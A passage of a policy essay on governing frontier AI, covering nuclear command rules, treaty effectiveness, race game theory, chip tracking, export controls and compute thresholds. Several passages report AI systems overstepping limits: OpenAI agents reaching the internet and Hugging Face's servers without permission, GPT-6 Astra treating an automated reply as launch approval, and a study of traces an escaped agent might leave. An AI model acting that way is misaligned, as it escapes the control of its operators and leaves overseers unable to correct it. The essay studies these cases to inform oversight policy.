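The language a model is tested in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The prompt made launching the best move and never mentioned civilians, so the high rates are weak evidence about real military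 advice. But the difference between languages suggests that testing a military adviser only in English is not enough to certify it.

### Whether a human in the loop would have stopped Skynet

None of these models had a person checking its decisions, and the usual legal remedy is to require one. A human-in-the-loop rule would have blocked Skynet's launch in the second film if it had still been in force and built into the launch system.

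A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 supports such a rule. A warning system reported five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and partly because he did not fully trust the new system.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. An officer who has watched a system perform well for ten years may be less suspicious of its recommendations. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials could come to carry out a model's proposals with so little thought that the model is effectively in charge. In an extreme case from AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, the model asked for permission and sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

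A small loss of vigilance can greatly increase the risk that officers are fooled by a false alarm. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm a year. If officers recognize 99% of them as false, the chance that they are fooled at least once in 30 years is about 26%. If habit lowers that rate to 90%, the chance rises to about 96%. Both cases would comply with the law, because a human was in the loop throughout.

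Checking a warning also takes time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine can arrive much sooner. After the military has detected and assessed an attack, a president may have only minutes to decide and must rely largely on the warning system. A law could forbid any launch before a nuclear explosion has confirmed the attack. Commanders who fear losing their missiles on the ground would probably resist such a law.

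In the second film, Skynet attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike. A Russian rule requiring human approval for a launch would not prevent the response, because the incoming missiles are real and the human would have good reason to approve it. Each country's safety therefore depends on the launch controls of the others, including those of the two nuclear-armed states that have made no promise.

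A human-in-the-loop rule also depends on a system having only the powers people gave it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet, and then Hugging Face's servers, without anyone's permission. A law about who may authorise a launch cannot by itself stop a program that forges the authorisation. To prevent this, the human step would have to be physical, such as two officers turning keys on equipment without a network connection, which is much harder to fake than a click on a screen. Section 1638 mentions "positive human actions" but does not specify what they must be.

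Physical keys would not help if the system deceived the people holding them, as Skynet deceives the military in the third film. A system that controlled the warning screens could persuade officers to launch the missiles themselves. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring evidence of an attack from at least two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, and forbidding any single AI system to process the data from both. Section 1638 contains no such requirement.

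## The record of past bans and treaties

Rules on nuclear command and bans on building dangerous AI both depend on other countries having similar rules. Governments would therefore need treaties, and most treaties have a disappointing record.

### How often treaties work

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, pooled existing research on the effects of treaties. They searched 24,096 records from 11 databases, found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effect in numbers, and combined 82 of them. These studies measured different things, from trade to child labour, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). If a treaty appears to cut child labour by 4 percentage points and the standard error is 2 points, the z-statistic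 is 2, about the level at which researchers usually stop attributing a result to chance.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

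Outside trade and finance, the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is evidence against modelling AI treaties on California's SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure.

Treaties' effects also tended to shrink as more countries took part in the negotiations, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Hoffman's own article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, reports that studies measuring effects from ratification found much smaller ones than studies measuring from signing, and that studies measuring from a treaty's entry into force found none. He infers that treaties work mainly by changing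 what governments consider normal.

These findings describe averages, and the pooled estimates cover only 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. A z-statistic also combines the size of an effect with the precision of the study, so it is better for detecting whether a treaty had an effect than for measuring how large the effect was. Statistical methods are also poorly suited to treaties that try to prevent a rare event, such as a country's first nuclear test, because there are few events to count.

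Selection is another difficulty, because states often join treaties they would have obeyed anyway, which can make a useless treaty look effective. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept this problem but argue that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them afterwards. Selection can also make an effective treaty look useless, if governments sign it because the problem it addresses is getting worse at home.

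### Four technologies that states tried to stop

A legislator considering a ban on one particular technology can learn more from four past attempts than from an average, because the four differ in how easily outsiders could see the forbidden activity and how much anyone stood to gain from it.

| Technology | Visibility | Reward for cheating | Inspection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fairly high, since fuel plants are large and tests shake the ground | High | International inspectors | Nine nuclear-armed states |
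| Biological weapons | Low, since the work resembles medical research | Uncertain | None | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | High, since the gases show up in the air | Low once substitutes existed | National reports and air measurements | Almost complete phase-out |
| Human reproductive cloning | Low until a birth | Very low | None internationally | No confirmed birth |

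In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons. The other members promised not to acquire any and got help with civilian nuclear power in return. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though American security guarantees and pressure on allies are probably much of the reason.

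The inspectors have also missed violations. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then sought wider access, including to undeclared sites. North Korea acted more openly, withdrawing from the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

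Frontier AI models, like nuclear weapons, require scarce industrial inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips. Unlike a bomb, a model can be copied once it is built, so a country that steals its weights can run as many copies as its hardware allows.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the nuclear treaty by banning an entire class of weapons for everyone. But it provided no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

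In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already offers a legal basis for making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that states would only have to clarify this. It adds that even a clarification would probably be difficult to agree.

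The Soviet deception was possible because dangerous and useful research look much the same from outside, and the same is true of AI. A laboratory trying to improve a model's planning might be building a medical assistant or an agent that could escape its operators. An insider revealed what satellites and diplomats had failed to establish about the Soviet program. That is a good argument for whistleblower protection, although a defector who arrives 15 years after the work began would be far too late for AI.

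The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* calls it a notable exception among environmental treaties and credits it with phasing out 98% of these substances. It helped that a small number of companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes instead, and that richer members paid poorer ones to switch. The treaty also penalized countries that stayed outside it by restricting trade with them, which fits the finding of Hoffman and colleagues that enforcement helps.

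Cheating on the Montreal Protocol left evidence in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had unexpectedly risen. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Nobody can detect an AI training run this way. Frontier AI does resemble CFCs in having few producers, and if a ban applied only to more powerful models, today's models could serve as the substitute. But companies seem unlikely to accept that substitute, since they expect the more powerful models to earn far more.

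Human reproductive cloning seemed close in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. The UN tried to write a binding treaty, but states disagreed over whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. The United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

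The law is not the main reason that no one is known to have cloned a person. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts, so anyone trying to clone a person would have to expect many failed pregnancies, and a cloned child offers a government or company almost nothing of value. The taboo against cloning is also weaker than it looks. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a closely related taboo when he announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court sent him to prison only after they had been born. AI can also be developed in private, and it offers a far larger reward.

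None of the four cases combines a large reward, work that is hard to detect, and the risk that a single failure would be irreversible. Nuclear weapons are probably the closest case, because states badly wanted them and a treaty still slowed their spread. But that treaty required the leading powers to give up very little at first, while a ban on superintelligence would have to stop those in the lead.

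### The race argument

The most common objection to restricting AI is that a country that does so gives a rival the lead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A treaty could answer this objection by restricting both sides, but each may suspect the other of cheating.

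Suppose that secretly breaking a ban brings a state a gain worth 10, and that other states impose penalties worth 40 if they find out. If the chance of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is 10 − 40p, so a state that cares only about these gains and losses will comply only if p exceeds 25%. This assumes that a state keeps its gain when caught. If it loses the gain as well, the expected value becomes 10(1 − p) − 40p, and the threshold falls to 20%.

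The penalty matters as much as detection. If other governments are likely to impose the penalty only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 20 and the chance of detection needed to deter a violation rises to 50%. If they will never impose it, even perfect inspection deters nobody. This may be why oversight and transparency achieved so little by themselves in the treaties Hoffman and colleagues examined. The Soviet biological programme faced neither inspectors nor a credible penalty.

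The scheme cannot deter cheating if the reward is large enough. If superintelligence were expected to bring a gain of 50, cheating would be worthwhile even if detection were certain, because the penalty is only 40. Many people who want to build superintelligence expect it to bring lasting economic and military dominance, so ordinary trade sanctions might not be enough.

Faster projects are also harder to detect. If inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project in any year, they have about a 27% chance of discovering one that lasts three years, just above the 25% needed in the original example. For a project that lasts six months, the chance is only about 5%. Inspectors must also discover the project before it succeeds, because a state that already had a decisive advantage would have little to fear from a penalty.

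Supporters of a ban reply that no state gains from a system that nobody controls. This changes the reward in the model. Suppose the secret project has a probability q of ending in a loss of control, with a payoff of −100 to the cheating state, and otherwise has a payoff of 10. Leaving detection aside, the expected value of cheating is 10(1 − q) − 100q, which is negative once q exceeds about 9%. A government that believed q was above that level would comply with the ban even without monitoring.

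This reply is strong, and it distinguishes AI from the nuclear arms race, in which each side could expect to control its own bombs. But it works only on a government that believes in the danger. A leader who thinks that the country's engineers will keep control, or that only the rival's engineers are careless, will see almost no risk in continuing. The reply is also weaker as a defence of stopping alone, because if a rival is going to build the system anyway, a country that stops still bears much of the danger and gives up the lead.

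For that reason, the race argument applies much more strongly to some laws than to others. A duty to report an incident takes some staff time, while a ban on large training runs could erase a country's entire lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) supports a worldwide halt but concedes that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. It argues that a deal between the United States and China alone, without global enforcement, would probably hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up.

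In at least one case, a country stopped first. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union responded by secretly expanding its own programme. Someone making the race argument would have correctly predicted the cheating, but the United States seems to have lost little, because it still had nuclear weapons and the Soviet programme brought no decisive advantage. A country that stopped developing AI could not count on losing so little.

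### A treaty that covers AI and a draft that would stop it

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires members to assess and manage the risks of AI systems, but it does not address the AI race. Governments began signing it in Vilnius in September 2024, and the signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, an article on the Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA, reports that the European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, which left the final decision to the EU's member governments.

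The convention would do little about a machine uprising. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but gives members more freedom in how they deal with other private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. It excludes national defence, so it would not cover Skynet. China has not signed it. The conference of members that oversees it cannot impose sanctions. The evidence from Hoffman and colleagues suggests that a treaty designed this way is unlikely to change much.

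Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted a far stricter proposal, a treaty that would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the treaty would ban some training that SB 53 does not regulate. It would also have ruled out some models that anyone can now download, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training took about four times the permitted number of operations.

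The draft would put nearly all AI chips under inspection to make cheating visible. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each could also check compliance with its own intelligence services, so neither would have to trust the other or an international agency. Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans, and members could if necessary "disrupt" a project to build superintelligence. These inspections would go well beyond the checks on declared sites, which failed in Iraq, and the draft includes the enforcement that most treaties lack.

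The ban on research may be the hardest part to police. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms gradually weaken any compute threshold, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to uncover violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same problem with concealment, and ideas are even easier to hide than laboratories.

They acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. No government has adopted either one.

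### Proposals from the companies

Some of the people leading AI development have asked for a way to slow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg later implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

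Companies, like states, may be tempted to speed up while others slow down, and a voluntary promise carries no penalty for doing so. Rivals that agree to restrain development may also violate competition law unless a government approves the arrangement. These obstacles may help explain why the one step Anthropic took alone was letting in evaluators, which gives up relatively little of its lead.

Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. A briefing creates no obligations, but the Council can bind every UN member without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws against helping terrorists and other non-state groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI is legally conceivable, but any of the five permanent members,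 including the United States and China, could veto it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China have moved faster, but not very far. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as hoping to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". That goal is a promising place to start. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the nuclear treaty for a similar reason, since it mainly restrained other countries.

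In September the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold further talks by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two sides' published texts, in which the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council to an "AI" dialogue. Washington uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, so the difference is mostly one of style, but negotiators would have to settle it before they could define a forbidden system.

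The incident channel needs national laws to work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which reports to share. He thought an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. When OpenAI's agents did much the same to Hugging Face, California's law did not require a report, so an American official might have had nothing to send. The need for national laws partly answers the race argument, because a country that regulates its own developers also gets the information a treaty partner would ask for.

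Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This would go further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state-run Global Times reported that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

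An understanding that one side describes in a television interview is weak evidence of a commitment. It sets no penalty, provides for no inspection and leaves "major" undefined. If Hoffman is right that treaties work mainly by changing what governments consider normal, such statements might still have some value. But he studied formal treaties, which governments had written down and signed. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough.

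Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He told a panel covered by VOA that China is near enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up, so it has a reason to keep going. The dispute over chips supports his view. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China threatened countermeasures. Inspectors would have to count these same chips under a treaty like MIRI's. Officials expected the two presidents to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

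## Chips and compute: can the rules be policed?

A treaty like MIRI's depends on inspectors finding AI chips, and so does any national law that limits training. Chips are probably the hardest part of AI development to hide. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months if they ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Only a few companies can supply that many. Nvidia and AMD design most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China. The few manufacturers that make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

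The chips also need a lot of electricity. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* calculates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would draw about 125 megawatts. Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of their imported H200s in Hong Kong, but the 47 data centres there have a combined capacity of only about 581 megawatts, and the companies could find nowhere to install the chips. A developer planning a secret training run would have the same trouble finding a site, and would also have to hide the power supply.

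### Five ways to check

The simplest check is a register in which chipmakers would record each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners would report every resale. An inspector could then compare the list with the machines in a data centre. A full register is only a proposal, but parts of one exist. A US rule of November 2026 requires monthly reports on certain chips that suppliers send to American-owned companies in five countries. The reports must include the quantity and the final user. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

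A register goes out of date when somebody moves a chip without reporting it. Location verification would catch this by sending the chip a challenge that only it can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so a reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must come from within about 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

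Location tracking has only just moved beyond prototypes. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia will require some foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's announcement weakens that objection, but it applies to customers who have a reason to leave the software running because they want more chips. The software is still unproven against smugglers, who would try to disable or spoof it.

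Cloud providers know who pays for their chips, and a law can require them to find out who owns those customers and report the largest ones. The November rule requires similar checks from data centres abroad, but not from those in the United States. Officials will therefore learn more from it about a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia than about a frontier developer in California. American officials also inspect foreign sites, which they call end-use checks. An inspection can confirm that the chips were there that day, but they may be moved the day after.

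Inspectors who have counted every chip must still check what the chips compute. To make this possible, a developer would save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data used between them. An inspector would choose some intervals at random, repeat the computation and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, checking 300 of them would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Researchers have tried parts of this method on small models, but it is far from ready for regulators to use. It also cannot find a training run that the developer never logged, so inspectors would still need a reliable register of chips.

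These checks mainly cover training, so detecting an agent that has already escaped requires other methods. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 practitioners and identified 12 traces that such an agent might leave. They give most weight to network traffic to the few cloud providers that run frontier models, because an agent that relies on one of these models must contact its provider for every step of reasoning. They think outsiders have little chance of spotting an AI system that copies itself across the internet, but that regulators would have a good chance if they could see providers' private data. This is an argument for giving regulators that access by law.

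Nobody had tested these methods on a real escape when the study appeared in June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came less than three weeks later, and OpenAI, which had the best view of the agents' activity, did not notice it in time.

### Megaspeed and the limits of detection

The United States already polices chips through its export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to license sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls exist to protect American security and technological leadership, so they apply to Chinese laboratories regardless of how careful they are. But they are still the best real-world test available of whether a safety rule could be enforced, because both require officials to know where chips are and to act when chips go missing.

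ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the reported Nvidia chip purchases of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, at $7.5 billion or more. US authorities suspected that some of these chips were going to China. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list that month.

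Yet a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to a New York Times investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship.

In the Megaspeed chip smuggling case, Nvidia told the US government that its inspections had found the hardware where it was supposed to be. According to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*, Bloomberg's analysis of trade records then indicated that the inventory had missed 50,000 chips sold through Nvidia's hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but would not disclose how many chips it found. A register that tracked chips through resellers would probably have exposed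 the discrepancy sooner.

The longer delay came from decisions about enforcement. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang* reports that other agencies proposed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, which imposes extra licence requirements on exports to a company, but Commerce did not act. In late 2025 the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case. Business Today reports that BIS had enough evidence to proceed.

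Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case had become a national scandal by then. Better tracking technology would have done little to shorten this delay. As with the treaty model in the previous section, detecting a violation doesn't deter anyone if no penalty follows.

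Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, before the transfer, and they declined to meet him. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* says this sequence does not show that the contact caused the transfer or won Nvidia favourable treatment. It is also uncertain whether Megaspeed broke the law. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* notes that the authorities have disclosed no charges against the company, which denies any illegal transfers.

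Officials have charged 17 defendants in six other smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the departments' joint statement, quoted in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Nobody knows how many smugglers officials missed, so this figure can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

### Chips that the government approved

The United States also chose to allow many sales. On 19 November the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released normally confidential licensing records. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%. The approved chips would be enough for about 27 clusters, each able to complete a training run of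 10^26 operations in three months.

Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The approvals were a policy choice, so no tracking system would have prevented them.

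Few of the approved chips reached China. None had shipped by May, and in July the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. ByteDance and Tencent later received about 10,000 each. China's government had held up orders by requiring its own approval for every purchase, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. For much of 2026, Chinese import policy probably did more than American export law to keep these chips out.

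### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not state whether this covered renting out their computing power. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet the demand. Shilov's *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country* describes four Chinese nationals who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying hard drives with tens of terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented 300 servers there, with up to 2,400 Nvidia chips, and this broke no Malaysian law.

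The interim rule that BIS issued on 16 November targets this practice. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre gives companies from China, Russia, Iran or other countries under US arms embargoes access to more computing power than the equivalent of about 758 H100s. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

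This limit is strict by the standards of frontier training. At 40% of maximum speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. They would need only about 39 days to perform 10^24, the maximum MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. It calculates that each additional 10 percentage points of this rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. These figures are rough, and they measure computing power rather than the models' ability. A laboratory that steals weights or trains on a rival's outputs could fall further behind in compute than in ability.

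The rule has gaps. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. The rule also exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social media site. ChinaTalk notes that the operator of the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. BIS will have to determine whether such a customer is ranking videos or training a frontier model, and this kind of check is the least developed.

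The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it authority to regulate this. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered rentals all along. A safety regulator would have a stronger legal position if the legislature explicitly gave it power over cloud services at the start.

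Even so, companies began to respond before BIS had punished anyone under the new rule. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, Korea JoongAng Daily reports, and Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences.

### The year-end defence bill

Congress may write stronger controls into law. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would further restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China.

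The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the defence bill.

A former member of Congress argues against all three in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 Congress put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. The writer fears that chip buyers will also turn away from American suppliers, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. This also matters for safety, because American law can't track the Chinese chips that buyers might switch to. But China was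 already trying to become self-sufficient in chips, so looser controls might not keep those buyers for long.

### How compute thresholds age

Even with perfect tracking, a compute threshold would eventually stop being useful, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations at the end of 2026 would take 10^25 by early 2029, about 2.1 years later. If it falls sixfold a year, the same drop would take about 1.3 years. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

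In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall tenfold in about 2.2 years, with a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years.

The sixfold rate is slightly outside that range but still worth planning for. Epoch's estimate is based on how well models released up to 2023 predict text, not on how well they plan or break into computers.

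Legislators can respond by making the threshold adjustable, but they first have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of ability has to fall over time. If it started at 10^26 and fell threefold a year, it would reach about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years and cover many more developers. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models may have to rise, because frontier developers keep using more compute. Companies that want to be exempt are likely to lobby any regulator that can raise or lower the threshold. A second test based on ability would let the regulator cover a dangerous model that had used little compute, as the European Commission already can.

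### Open-weight models

Cheaper training also brings dangerous abilities within reach of developers who publish their weights. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If that lag holds and a closed model first shows a dangerous ability in January, anyone could download a model with a similar ability in May. A legislature that took a year to respond would be eight months too late to control who has it.

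A country can require developers to test models before publishing the weights, and it can punish those who publish without testing. But it cannot stop developers in other countries from publishing weights that its own residents can download. Courts cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain them to remove safeguards. Once an open-weight model has an ability, the law can only regulate how people use it and the hardware that runs the model.

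Hardware limits offer less protection against running a model than against training one. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and even MIRI's treaty would let people keep that many without monitoring, so someone could still run a private copy. Running thousands of copies would take a much larger cluster, which inspectors could find more easily. Bollinger and colleagues warn that agents leave fewer traces visible to outsiders as they move from cloud services to their owners' machines.

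The four-month lag might change if a law slowed the closed developers. Some open-weight developers train their models partly on the outputs of closed ones, so the law could slow them too. Or they could catch up and take the lead, and then nobody could recall the most capable models in the world. The outcome depends on how much the open developers rely on the closed ones. A national law would do much more good if it slowed both groups than if it let the open developers take the lead.

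### Surveillance and concentrated power

Closing all these gaps would require governments to monitor a great deal of computing, which critics say would create another danger. A government that knows who rents every large cluster, and can refuse permission, could favour its friends, deny a rival computing power, or reserve the most powerful AI for itself.

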